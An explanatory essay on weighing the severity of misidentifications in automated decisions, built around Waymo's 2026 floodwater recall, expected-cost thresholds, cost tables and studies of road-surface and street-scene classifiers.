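# Weighing the Severity of Misidentifications in an Agent's Decisions

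## Misreading a road: belief, action and the cost of error

When a machine acts on what it recognises, some errors have far worse consequences than others. A self-driving car has to judge from sensor data whether the road ahead is dry, icy or under water, and it has to brake or carry on before anyone can check the judgement. Mistaking a puddle for a flood delays the passengers by a few minutes, but if the car mistakes a flood for a puddle, they may drown. Decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person or a program that chooses among actions) should act under such uncertainty, takes into account both how probable each error is and how bad it would be.

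On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into floodwater on a road in San Antonio, Texas, and the current washed it into Salado Creek. That day 4.42 inches of rain fell at the city's airport, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt. Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

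Four days later Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the driving software of 3,791 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is the main public record of what the car did. Waymo wrote in it that on a road with a 40 mph limit the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". It also described the defect in general terms, writing that on higher-speed roads its vehicles may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane that they may be unable to cross. Waymo put the share of recalled vehicles with the defect at 100 per cent, as one would expect of a fault in software rather than in a part that is sometimes badly made.

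The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that Waymo tied the recall to the severe weather in San Antonio, though the form does not name the city.

Waymo had applied an interim remedy on the day of the accident. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to bar the fleet from driving in conditions with a raised risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when the regulator, NHTSA, replied on 11 May. The letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to describe that fix in an amended report.

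### What the sensors show, what the agent believes and what it does

The San Antonio accident is easier to think about if we separate the evidence the car received, the belief its software formed from that evidence, and the action that followed.

The evidence is the data available to the software: camera images, radar and laser returns, the map, and possibly information from outside the car, such as weather warnings. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day, both tagged as a "considerable" threat, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. A shining surface in the lane is more likely to be floodwater during a flash flood warning than on a dry afternoon after a street sweeper has passed, so two cars with identical camera images could reasonably form different beliefs.

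A machine's belief is the set of probabilities that its software assigns to the possible states of the road after processing the evidence, such as the probability that water ahead is passable or impassable. The action is what the car then does with its brakes and steering. The same belief can lead to different actions, depending on the rule that connects them. If the software gives a flood a one-in-ten chance, the car might stop under one rule and drive on under another.

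Waymo's account covers the evidence in outline and the action fairly exactly. The middle is missing. Waymo gave no figure for how probable the software took an impassable flood to be, and it did not set out the rule that turned the detection into a reduction in speed. It left blank the field on the form headed "Description of the cause". Several quite different faults would fit the record that remains:

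- The software may have given an impassable flood a very low probability, in which case the error lay in the belief.
- It may have given the flood a substantial probability and combined it with too low a cost for driving into deep water.
- Waymo's engineers may have written a fixed response, such as slowing for any standing water, with no weighing of consequences at all.
- The software may have treated stopping as too dangerous, since on a fast road the driver behind may not stop in time.

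Waymo reported the defect only on higher-speed roads, which fits the last possibility slightly better than the others. It would also fit a car that recognized how bad the water was too late to stop at that speed. The natural reading, that the car detected the flood but gave too little weight to its severity, is therefore an interpretation. It may well be correct, but neither the regulator nor Waymo has published a finding to that effect. The record establishes only that detecting a possible hazard did not keep the car out of it.

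A later Waymo recall is more informative on this point. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, Waymo reported that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because the software might fail to recognise the zone, might be "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The first is a fault of belief, while the second is a fault in the choice of action that better recognition alone would not fix. In Phoenix in April, Waymo's cars had driven past ramp-closure signs without recognising them. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, and for these Waymo offered both explanations without saying how many cars each applied to.

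Waymo addressed both faults with a software update that improved how its cars recognise construction zones and ranked those zones higher against other hazards. The update also made the cars slow down when they detect that they *may* be in such a zone, which changed how they act under uncertainty. In November California barred Waymo from its freeways after its cars entered more construction zones, and Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

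### Labels, probabilities and costs

A hypothetical example helps define the terms. A car is travelling at 40 mph at dusk, after rain, and a dark, shining patch covers the lane ahead. The patch is either shallow water that the car can cross or a flood too deep for it.

The car's software includes a *classifier*, a program that assigns sensor data to one of a fixed list of classes. Given the image of the patch, the classifier returns the label "shallow". Many classifiers first compute a number for each class. If the software interprets these numbers as probabilities, such as 98 per cent for shallow and 2 per cent for deep, they are its *class probabilities*, the probabilities it gives to each possible state of the road after processing the image. The label gives only the most probable class, so it would also be "shallow" if the figures were 51 and 49 per cent, although most people would want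 the car to behave very differently in the two cases.

A *misidentification* is taking one thing for another. If the patch is deep and the classifier returns "shallow", it has failed to recognise a real hazard, which is a *miss*, or false negative. Returning "deep" for a shallow patch is a *false alarm*, or false positive, because the reported hazard does not exist. The San Antonio car fits neither category neatly. Waymo says its software detected the water, so this was not a miss in the plain sense. But "potentially untraversable" could describe a probability of 2 per cent or 90 per cent, and the record does not show which.

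None of these terms says how much an error matters. For that the agent needs a *cost table*, which lists the cost of each action in each true state of the world. The invented car has two actions open to it, and its table could look like this:

| Action | The patch is shallow | The patch is deep |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 1,000 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 |

The figures are made up, and only their proportions matter. The 10 stands for the delay and the small chance that a following driver hits the stationary car. The 1,000 stands for the harm that deep moving water does to a car, and perhaps to the people in it.

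The rows of the table are actions rather than classifier labels such as "shallow", because a label does no damage until the car acts on it. If the classifier mistakes the flood for a puddle while the car is waiting at a red light, and corrects the label before the light changes, the misidentification is serious but causes no loss. A car can also detect the danger and still suffer the full loss if the detection doesn't change what it does, which is closer to what happened in San Antonio. Slowing is an awkward case because the loss depends on what the car does next. The loss is roughly that of stopping if the car looks again and stops at the water's edge, but near that of the flood if it drives in anyway.

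Stopping is not always safe either. One rider told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her Waymo first got stuck in a flooded church parking lot, where it had tried to pull over for safety.

The last term is *equal error costs*, the assumption that every misidentification is equally bad, so that only the number of errors matters. Anyone who judges a classifier by the percentage it gets right implicitly makes this assumption. Suppose two classifiers label the same 1,000 patches of water. The first makes twenty errors, all false alarms. The second makes ten, each time labeling a deep flood as shallow. The second is twice as good by error count, but a car that relied on its labels would drive into deep water ten times.

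### When an unlikely hazard should determine the action

In the invented scene, the label "shallow" is very probably correct. If the probabilities are accurate, a car that meets a hundred such patches can cross about ninety-eight of them without trouble, and stopping at those would be unnecessary. The central question is when an unlikely hazard should still determine the action.

An agent cannot let every possible danger decide its actions. At nearly every moment of an ordinary drive, there is some small probability that a parked car's door will open, a pedestrian will step off the kerb or a lorry will shed its load. A car that acted on all of these possibilities would never set off, or would stop so often that it endangered the traffic behind it. Nor can the agent ignore a danger whenever something harmless is more probable, since that rule sends the hypothetical car into roughly one deep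 flood for every fifty patches it meets. The agent needs a way to trade a small probability of a large loss against a large probability of a small one. The standard method is to weight each loss by its probability and compare the totals.

Rare situations matter more when many cars run the same software. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it provides more than half a million trips a week. At that volume, a situation that arises on one trip in a million comes up about once every two weeks, and every car would tend to respond to it in the same way. A human driver with poor instincts about floods is a danger mainly on their own trips, while a poor rule in a fleet's software applies in every city where the fleet operates.

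The outcome of a single case also doesn't settle whether the choice was a good one. The San Antonio car was empty, so the only loss was the car. With a family in the back seat, the same evidence and rule would presumably have produced the same action, and the harm could have been far greater. The reverse mistake, faulting a good choice for its outcome, is just as common. If the invented car stops and the patch turns out to be a puddle, a passenger may feel that the car got it wrong, but stopping can still have been the right choice given the information the software had at the time.

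An operator can also spare its cars the decision of whether to enter a flooded lane, for example by keeping them parked during a storm. Waymo's interim remedy aimed to do this, but the approach depends on knowing in advance where the water will be. On 20 May, exactly a month after San Antonio and with the restrictions in force, an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo uses National Weather Service flash flood alerts to plan its response to floods, but the car reached the water before any alert had been issued, according to Claims Journal (2026). The company told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the alerts were "just one of the inputs" in its weather monitoring.

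CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that by September, when paid rides returned to the city, Waymo had adjusted its weather alerts and also updated its driving software to detect floodwater better and reroute in response. Waymo still relied on restrictions, and in November it suspended its Bay Area service before forecast storms, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Some floods come without a forecast, and the Atlanta paper asked Waymo how a car would respond to water on the road from a non-weather source, such as a broken main. Waymo did not answer.

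## Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost

An agent that has to weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely large one can go through its possible actions one at a time. For each action, it multiplies the cost in every possible state of the world by the probability of that state, and adds up the results. The sum is the action's *expected cost*, and the agent takes the action with the smallest sum. With P(s) for the probability of state s and C(a, s) for the cost of action a in that state, the calculation is:

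expected cost of a = Σ P(s) × C(a, s), summed over all states s

The software in the previous section's invented car gave the dark patch a 2 per cent chance of being deep. Driving on costs 1,000 if the patch is deep and nothing if it is shallow, so its expected cost is 0.02 × 1,000, or 20. Stopping costs 10 in either case. The car should therefore stop, even though the patch is almost certainly shallow. Any one crossing costs either nothing or 1,000, and 20 is the average over many such crossings if the software's probabilities are accurate.

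According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the best-known version of this rule comes from Leonard Savage's 1954 book, and Frank Ramsey proposed something close to it in 1926. Savage's theory can be laid out as a table with acts as rows, states of the world as columns and an outcome in each cell. For a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella, the columns are "rain" and "no rain". Philosophers and economists usually fill the cells with utilities, which measure how good each outcome is, and look for the act with the highest expected utility. Costs are utilities with the sign reversed, so this is also the act with the lowest expected cost.

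In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) set out the rule of lowest expected cost for classifiers. He treated a prediction as a decision to act as if a particular class were true, which can be best even when another class is more probable. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

### The threshold between two actions

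With two states and two actions, the whole rule comes down to one number. Let p be the probability that a hazard is present, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Responding to the hazard costs F if the hazard is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Ignoring the hazard costs M if it is present, so its expected cost is p × M. Responding is cheaper when

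(1 − p) × F < p × M

Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), and dividing by the bracket gives

p > F / (F + M)

The fraction on the right is the *threshold*, the hazard probability at which the best action changes. At the threshold, the two actions are equally good.

*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) contains the same formula written as 1 / (1 + r), where r is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. This form makes it easy to see how quickly the threshold falls:

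| A miss costs this many times a false alarm | Respond when the hazard probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33.3% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Acting on the more probable state is right only in the first row. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the agent should respond even when the chance of a hazard is only about 1 in 1,000. For large ratios, the threshold is close to one divided by the ratio, so making a miss ten times as costly lowers the threshold to about a tenth of its value.

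Changing the threshold changes only some decisions. In a medical screening example from the same work, a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, so the threshold is a third. Patients whose probability of having the condition is below a third or above a half get the same decision as they would with a threshold of a half. The entire 17.4 per cent reduction in expected cost comes from the patients in between.

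The same formula appears in medicine as the threshold model. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it, but clinicians have not used it widely, according to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018). That paper gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it isn't very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before using it for a suspicious lung lesion, so a threshold can also lie well above 50 per cent.

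The derivation assumed that correct decisions cost nothing, but stopping in front of a real flood cost the invented car 10. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that subtracting a constant from any column of the table does not change the best decision, because it lowers the cost of every action in that state by the same amount. Subtracting 10 from the "deep" column leaves 990 for driving on and 0 for stopping. The threshold is then 10 / (10 + 990), or 1 per cent, and the car's 2 per cent is above it.

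### Three actions at the flooded lane

So far the car could only drive on or stop. Most drivers would slow down first, so the table below adds that option. Its figures are again invented, and they replace the earlier ones.

| Action | The lane is passable | The lane is impassable |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 10,000 |
| Slow | 1 | 4,000 |
| Stop | 20 | 20 |

Slowing in front of a passable lane delays the car by a few seconds. The 4,000 is an average, since a car that has slowed may or may not detect how deep the water is in time to stop. It is roughly right if the car still drives into the water four times in ten and otherwise stops at the edge. The 20 represents the delay and the danger from traffic behind, which don't depend on the water.

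With p for the probability that the lane is impassable, the expected costs are:

- Continue: 10,000p
- Slow: 1 × (1 − p) + 4,000p, which is 1 + 3,999p
- Stop: 20

Continuing is cheaper than slowing as long as 10,000p is less than 1 + 3,999p, which means p below 1/6,001, or about 0.017 per cent. Slowing is cheaper than stopping as long as 1 + 3,999p is less than 20, which means p below 19/3,999, or about 0.475 per cent. Between those two figures the car should slow, and above the higher one it should stop. A few values show how the costs diverge:

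| Probability that the lane is impassable | Continue | Slow | Stop | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.4 | 20 | Continue |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 20 | Slow |
| 0.3% | 30 | 13 | 20 | Slow |
| 1% | 100 | 41 | 20 | Stop |
| 10% | 1,000 | 401 | 20 | Stop |
| 49% | 4,900 | 1,961 | 20 | Stop |

A car that acts on the most probable label would continue in every row, because the label remains "passable" until p exceeds 50 per cent. In the last row, continuing has 245 times the expected cost of stopping. At 1 per cent, it already has five times the expected cost. Of 10,000 such lanes, about 100 would be impassable, and driving into them would cost 1,000,000. Stopping at all 10,000 would cost 200,000, although about 9,900 of the stops would be unnecessary.

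In this table, slowing is the best action only within a narrow range of p, even though it feels like a safe compromise. At p = 2 per cent, slowing has an expected cost of 81, about four times that of stopping. Waymo's car in San Antonio also slowed, but nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation for it because they don't have its probabilities and costs.

Medicine has a close parallel. A doctor who can order a further test has three options, which are to do nothing, test or treat, and the single treatment threshold splits into two. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* credits this extension to Pauker and Kassirer as well. Below the lower threshold the doctor rules the disease out, above the higher one they treat without testing, and in between they test. The width of the middle band depends on the test's accuracy.

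The middle band can also disappear. Continuing and stopping have the same expected cost at p = 0.2 per cent, and slowing is worth considering only if its expected cost is lower at that point. If slowing in front of an impassable lane cost more than about 9,500 instead of 4,000, it would not be the best action at any probability. The cost could be that high if a slowed car rarely stopped in time.

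### Which cost tables are coherent

Elkan's paper also sets basic requirements for a cost table, called the "reasonableness" conditions: in each state, the wrong decision must cost more than the right one. The flooded-lane table meets both conditions, since continuing costs less than stopping if the lane is passable and stopping costs far less if it is not. If only one condition fails, one action is at least as good in both states, and the agent can take it without checking the road.

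A related test applies to tables of any size. If one action costs at least as much as another in every state, the agent never needs to take it. Suppose the car could also swerve onto the verge, at a cost of 30 if the lane is passable and 500 if it is not. Stopping costs 20 in both states, so swerving can be removed from the table. However, the test doesn't rule out every action that is never the best choice. By the calculation above, slowing at a cost of 9,600 is never best, but it passes the test because it costs less than continuing into a flood and less than stopping before a puddle.

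Multiplying every entry in a cost table by the same positive number doesn't affect the decision. It only changes the unit, as when a firm reports its losses in pence instead of pounds. Every expected cost changes by the same factor, so the smallest remains the smallest. *What should AI see?* (2022) makes the same point about automated driving, where an engineer has to decide how much worse it is to mistake a human for the street than the street for a human. Only the relative size of the two costs matters. Elkan adds that raising or lowering every entry by the same amount doesn't affect the decision either. The four entries in a two-by-two table therefore affect the decision only through a single number, the threshold.

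Changing a probability can also have the same effect as changing a cost, as Ling and Sheng point out. If a car has two possible actions, setting the odds of a flood at half their true value leads to the same choices as setting the cost of missing a flood at half its proper value. The San Antonio car's behaviour at one flooded road therefore cannot show whether its software had set the odds or the cost too low.

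### One baseline for every cost

The mistake that Elkan spends most time on is measuring costs from different starting points. His example is a table that came with a well-known set of German credit data. It assigns the following costs to a bank's decisions:

| Decision | The applicant would default | The applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Grant the loan | 5 | 0 |

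Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two figures in the first row must be equal. Whoever wrote the table presumably counted a missed profit of 1 as a cost but counted the same profit as zero when the bank earned it. Elkan checks this by comparing two groups of four applicants. With one applicant of each of the four types, the bank earns 1 and loses 5, so it ends up 4 down. With four applicants who take loans and repay them, it ends up 4 ahead. The difference is 8, but the table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

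The faulty table still leads the bank to the right decision about each applicant. Ling and Sheng's result about columns explains why. The correct table has 0 for both refusals, 5 for a default and −1 for a repaid loan, and adding 1 to its second column gives the faulty table. Under either table, the bank should grant the loan if the chance of default is below one in six. But the faulty table's totals will mislead anyone who uses them to report losses or compare two lending systems.

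An inconsistency within a single column is worse, because it can change the decision itself. In the flooded-lane example, the entry for stopping in front of an impassable lane should not be 0, even though stopping was correct, because the passengers still lose time and a driver behind may still hit the car. When driving into the water costs 10,000, entering 0 hardly matters. It lowers the probability of an impassable lane above which the car should stop from 0.2 per cent to 0.1996 per cent. If driving into the water cost just 30, the correct table would have the car stop above 67 per cent and the faulty one above 40 per cent.

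Elkan's remedy is to measure every outcome relative to the agent's situation just before it decides, with gains as positive numbers and losses as negative ones. He also lets the entries vary from case to case. In his credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount and approving a legitimate one earns 2 per cent of it, while refusing a payment gains $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15 per cent, and a $10,000 payment when it is above about 2 per cent. A car's costs also vary with its speed, so one fixed table won't suit every road.

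### Costs of actions and costs of labels

Much research on classifiers assigns costs to labels instead of actions. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, studied a neural network that gives every pixel of a street scene a probability for each of 19 classes, such as road, building or person. The software normally labels each pixel with its most probable class. They point out that this rule already implies a choice of costs, namely that every confusion costs the same. The expected cost of a label is then that cost times the probability that the label is wrong, which is lowest for the most probable class.

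They then kept the network's probabilities and changed only the cost table that turned them into labels. One table made all confusions equally costly, one put people and other road users first, and one put the safety and comfort of the car's passengers first. In the part of the image where the street usually is, the results for people were as follows:

| Cost table | Share of person pixels found | Share of "person" labels that were correct |
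|---|---|---|
| Other road users first | 99.81% | 41.12% |
| All confusions equal | 94.98% | 89.87% |
| Passengers first | 70.07% | 93.88% |

The choice of costs strongly affects the results. Given the same images, the same network missed about 0.2 per cent of the person pixels under one table of costs and 30 per cent under another. Chan and colleagues chose the costs ad hoc, so the results don't show how a real manufacturer's priorities would work out.

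Assigning costs to labels works well enough when each label leads to one fixed action. Chan and colleagues rely on this link when they justify unequal costs by comparing an unnecessary emergency brake with overlooking a person. When a car can respond in several ways, a label no longer determines the action. The flooded lane has two possible labels and three possible actions, and neither label corresponds to slowing.

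Building caution into the labels also hides how certain each label is. Under the table that put other road users first, almost six in ten pixels labeled "person" belonged to something else. If the car's planning software receives only the labels, it can't tell an almost certain pedestrian from a shadow with a small chance of being one, so it may brake hard for both. If its designers have also added a safety margin, the system counts the severity of hitting a person twice. It is cleaner to give the planning software the class probabilities and apply the costs once, when the car chooses its action.

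A table of actions can also include options that don't correspond to any state of the world. Perello Nieto's *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making* gives an example in which a classifier may decline to answer at a cost of 2. With probabilities of 30 and 70 per cent for the two classes, the expected costs of the two answers are 6.3 and 0.9, so the classifier should give the second answer. If both answers had expected costs above 2, it should decline. For a car, the equivalent of declining might be looking again or asking a human operator for help.

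The same arithmetic works for more than two states, but a single threshold is no longer enough. In another of Perello Nieto's examples, three classes have probabilities of 50, 10 and 40 per cent, and the expected costs of acting on each are 27, 37 and −15 (a negative cost is a gain). Acting on the third class is therefore best, although the first is more probable. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) describes computing every expected cost this way as practical if the number of classes is moderate. A car choosing among a few responses to a few road conditions is well within that range. The method becomes impractical when the number of possible answers is very large, for example when a classifier may attach any combination of labels to one image.

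### What the rule assumes about states

The rule accounts only for the states in the table. If the table contains only "passable" and "impassable" and the water hides a collapsed road surface, that danger counts only to the extent that someone has included it under one of those two states. The states also have to be mutually exclusive, or the agent would count some possibilities twice.

In Savage's version of the theory, the agent's choice must not affect how probable the states are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. How long the smoker will live is a poor choice of state because it depends on the decision. When the car can either brake or not, the depth of the water in a lane is a suitable state because braking doesn't change it. "The driver behind fails to stop" is unsuitable because hard braking makes it more likely. The designer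 can replace it with something the car doesn't influence, such as how closely the other driver is following. Alternatively, the agent can use a separate set of probabilities for each action, as Richard Jeffrey's later theory allows.

Djulbegovic and colleagues found a subtler version of the problem in medicine. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot when a scan shows a new clot, but a new clot is also the harm that treatment should prevent. The harm then affects both the probability of the disease and the cost of leaving it untreated, and the usual threshold formula no longer applies. Someone could make the same mistake with the flooded lane by defining "impassable" as "bad enough to destroy the car". It is safer to define the state by the water's depth and speed and put the damage in the cost table.

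### Keeping beliefs apart from costs

The agent's probabilities also have to be at least accurate enough to fall on the right side of the threshold, and they should not change merely because the stakes do. An agent that raises its estimated probability of a flood because a flood would be terrible counts the severity twice, once in the probability and again in the cost.

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small language models for this fault. They first gave a model the facts of a case and asked only for a probability. Then, in a fresh conversation, they gave it the same facts and the cost of each kind of error, and asked for a probability and a decision. The cases came from 20 datasets in fields such as medicine, finance and education, and the costs implied thresholds between 9.1 and 90.9 per cent. In one case, a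 model had to decide whether to offer academic support to a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout cost 1,000, so the model should offer support if it put the risk above 9.1 per cent.

The models often got the problem wrong, although it is about as simple as a decision under uncertainty can be. They changed their probabilities once costs appeared, and they chose actions that conflicted with the probabilities they had just stated. Yamin and colleagues describe the largest commercial models as fairly coherent by comparison, based on earlier studies. Training the small models on worked decisions made them substantially more coherent, including in fields the training had not covered.

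In a second experiment, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details. For example, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support for the student with a remark that the support takes about 45 minutes. Without that cost there is no threshold, so the correct response is to name the missing figure and make no decision. A moving car doesn't have this option, because carrying on at the same speed is also an action. If its designers never set a cost for driving into floodwater, the car's behaviour will still imply one. A car that stops only when a flood is more likely than not behaves as if a needless stop were as bad as driving into the flood.

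### Putting every cost on one scale

Finally, the rule requires that all the costs be comparable, which is harder than ranking them, because the agent needs to know how many times worse one outcome is than another. Almost everyone would agree that losing a car is worse than losing a few minutes, and that ranking is the same whether the cost of driving into an impassable lane is 10,000 or 100. But if we ignore the option of slowing, reducing that cost from 10,000 to 100 raises the threshold for stopping from 0.2 to 20 per cent.

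John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, following an idea of Ramsey's, showed how to find such ratios by asking people to compare a guaranteed outcome with a gamble. For the flooded lane, a person would be asked how probable a flood would have to be before they considered stopping and driving on equally bad. Someone who answers "one in 500" is treating the flood as 500 times as bad as the stop. Where the figures for injury and death should come from is a separate and much more contested question.

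Some people deny that death belongs on the same scale as a delay, and other decision rules give catastrophes special treatment for similar reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that many people would refuse any gamble between losing their life and gaining $10, however small the chance of dying. It adds that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the small risk of being killed by a car.

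## Why equal error costs misstate the risk

Putting every cost on one scale is hard, so designers often skip it and have their software act on the most probable class. The software then makes the same decisions as it would if every misidentification had been assigned the same cost.

### The cost table behind the most probable class

According to Chan and colleagues, choosing the most probable class is by far the most common decision rule in deep learning. This rule minimizes expected cost when all errors cost the same. If every wrong label costs λ, choosing class k has an expected cost of λ × (1 − P(k)), which is lowest for the most probable class.

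Conversely, if correct labels cost nothing, always picking the most probable label minimises expected cost in every case only when all errors cost the same. Suppose a road can only be dry or icy. Software that follows this rule switches labels at 50 per cent, so the two labels must have the same expected cost at that point. Mistaking ice for a dry road must therefore cost as much as mistaking a dry road for ice. Now add "flooded" as a third class, with probabilities of 45 per cent for dry, 45 for icy and 10 for flooded. The software is again at the point of switching between "dry" and "icy", so their expected costs must be equal. Confusing those two adds the same amount to each, so calling a flood "dry" must cost as much as calling it "icy". Repeating the argument for the other pairs shows that all the error costs must be equal.

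In the flooded-lane table, a stop costs 20. At that cost, a car that stops only when the chance of an impassable lane exceeds 50 per cent behaves as though driving into the water cost 40 rather than 10,000.

Accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, also weights all errors equally. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that for two classes, accuracy equals one minus twice the average cost per case if each error costs half a unit. The paper gives prostate cancer screening as an example. A miss can lead to death, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Judging the screening by its accuracy implies that these two outcomes are equally bad.

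Flores and colleagues also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for two-class problems at two of the conferences, with a share above 50 per cent. At the third, a health conference, researchers preferred a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases.

Equal costs need not affect how a classifier learns. Many classifiers train by minimising *log loss*, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the true class shrinks. Flores and colleagues explain that log loss averages the cost of decisions over every possible ratio between the two kinds of error, with extra weight on extreme ratios. A designer who thinks a flood is 500 times as bad as a stop can therefore still use the resulting probabilities. The assumption of equal costs enters after training, when someone turns the probabilities into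 labels or uses accuracy to choose among finished models.

### Two systems on 100,000 road segments

Error counts are most misleading when a hazard is both rare and severe. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 road segments, 100 are flooded. Driving into a flood costs 10,000 and any stop costs 20, as in the flooded-lane table. System A misses 40 floods and gives 10 false alarms, while System B misses 2 and gives 998 false alarms. For comparison, the table also includes a car that never stops and one that stops at every segment.

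| System | Floods missed | False alarms | Total errors | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 99.95% | 401,400 |
| B | 2 | 998 | 1,000 | 99.00% | 41,920 |
| Never stops | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99.90% | 1,000,000 |
| Always stops | 0 | 99,900 | 99,900 | 0.10% | 2,000,000 |

System A's 40 misses cost 400,000, and its 70 stops, of which 60 are correct, cost 1,400. System B's 2 misses cost 20,000, and its 1,096 stops cost 21,920. B makes 20 times as many errors as A and is less accurate than a car with no flood detection, but its total cost is about a tenth of A's.

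However, caution doesn't always lower the total cost. Stopping at every segment costs twice as much as never stopping, because only 0.1 per cent of the segments are flooded and a stop is worthwhile only when the chance of a flood is above 0.2 per cent. B does well because it stops at about one segment in ninety and still catches nearly every flood.

The result doesn't depend much on the figure of 10,000. B is better than A as long as driving into a flood has a severity above 540, or 27 times that of a stop. A designer can therefore choose B without knowing whether driving into a flood is 100 or 10,000 times as bad as a stop.

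B's weakness is that 91 per cent of its stops are unnecessary. Passengers might lose patience with it, or the operator might switch the detector off, and the assumed cost of 20 per false alarm may not cover those effects. But A would be the better system only if each false alarm cost more than about 380, which is 19 times the assumed figure.

### Judging road-surface classifiers

Research on road surfaces has several examples of this problem. *RoadFormer* (2025) describes a neural network that sorts road images into dry, wet, water, snow and ice with 96.50 per cent accuracy. The paper also gives the network's *recall*, the share of each class that it finds, and its *precision*, the share of its labels that are correct. None of these figures takes severity into account. The network tended to confuse dry roads with wet ones and wet roads with standing water. An error of either kind lowers accuracy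 by the same amount, although only the second kind could send a car into standing water at speed.

Sutter, Sulia and colleagues (2025), in *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning*, thought accuracy alone was insufficient for choosing a model. They built a classifier for New York State's roadside cameras that was correct for 81.5 per cent of images from cameras outside its training data. Because they especially wanted to avoid missing severe snow, they shortlisted models by average recall over five road conditions, then compared accuracy. The final system combines the outputs of five models in three ways. If all three results disagree, it reports the most severe condition.

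Both choices make some errors count for more than others, though Sutter and colleagues never wrote down the weights. Averaging recall makes an error count for more when the true condition is rare in the data, but rare conditions aren't necessarily dangerous. They also found that 95.5 per cent of the errors were between neighbouring conditions, such as snow and severe snow. It is reassuring that the classifier rarely confused very different conditions, but this is little evidence about harm, since a wet road and a snowy one are also neighbouring conditions.

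Unstated error costs can also make a system more likely to miss the hazard. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (2026) notes that safety functions such as automatic emergency braking assume dry-road friction in their calculations to avoid false positives. Engineers who make this assumption accept that the car may brake too late on ice in exchange for fewer needless interventions on dry asphalt. That choice may be reasonable where ice is rare, but it still depends on a judgement about how serious each error is.

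### Changing nothing but the costs

Chan and colleagues' 2019 street-scene experiment, introduced in the previous section, demonstrates this clearly because the network stayed the same throughout. They took a DeepLabv3+ network already trained on Cityscapes, a collection of urban street images, and ran it on the collection's validation images. They then sorted the 19 Cityscapes classes into six groups and set costs between 1 and 1,000 for confusing one group with another.

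The "altruistic" table, which puts other road users first, assigns a penalty of 1,000 to labeling a person as road and 1 to labeling road as a person. If road and person were the only possibilities, the software should choose "person" whenever its probability was above about 0.1 per cent. Unsurprisingly, most of its "person" labels were wrong. The "egoistic" table puts the passengers first. It assigns a penalty of 1,000 to mistaking a building or wall for a person, which might make the car brake unnecessarily, and 1 to the reverse.

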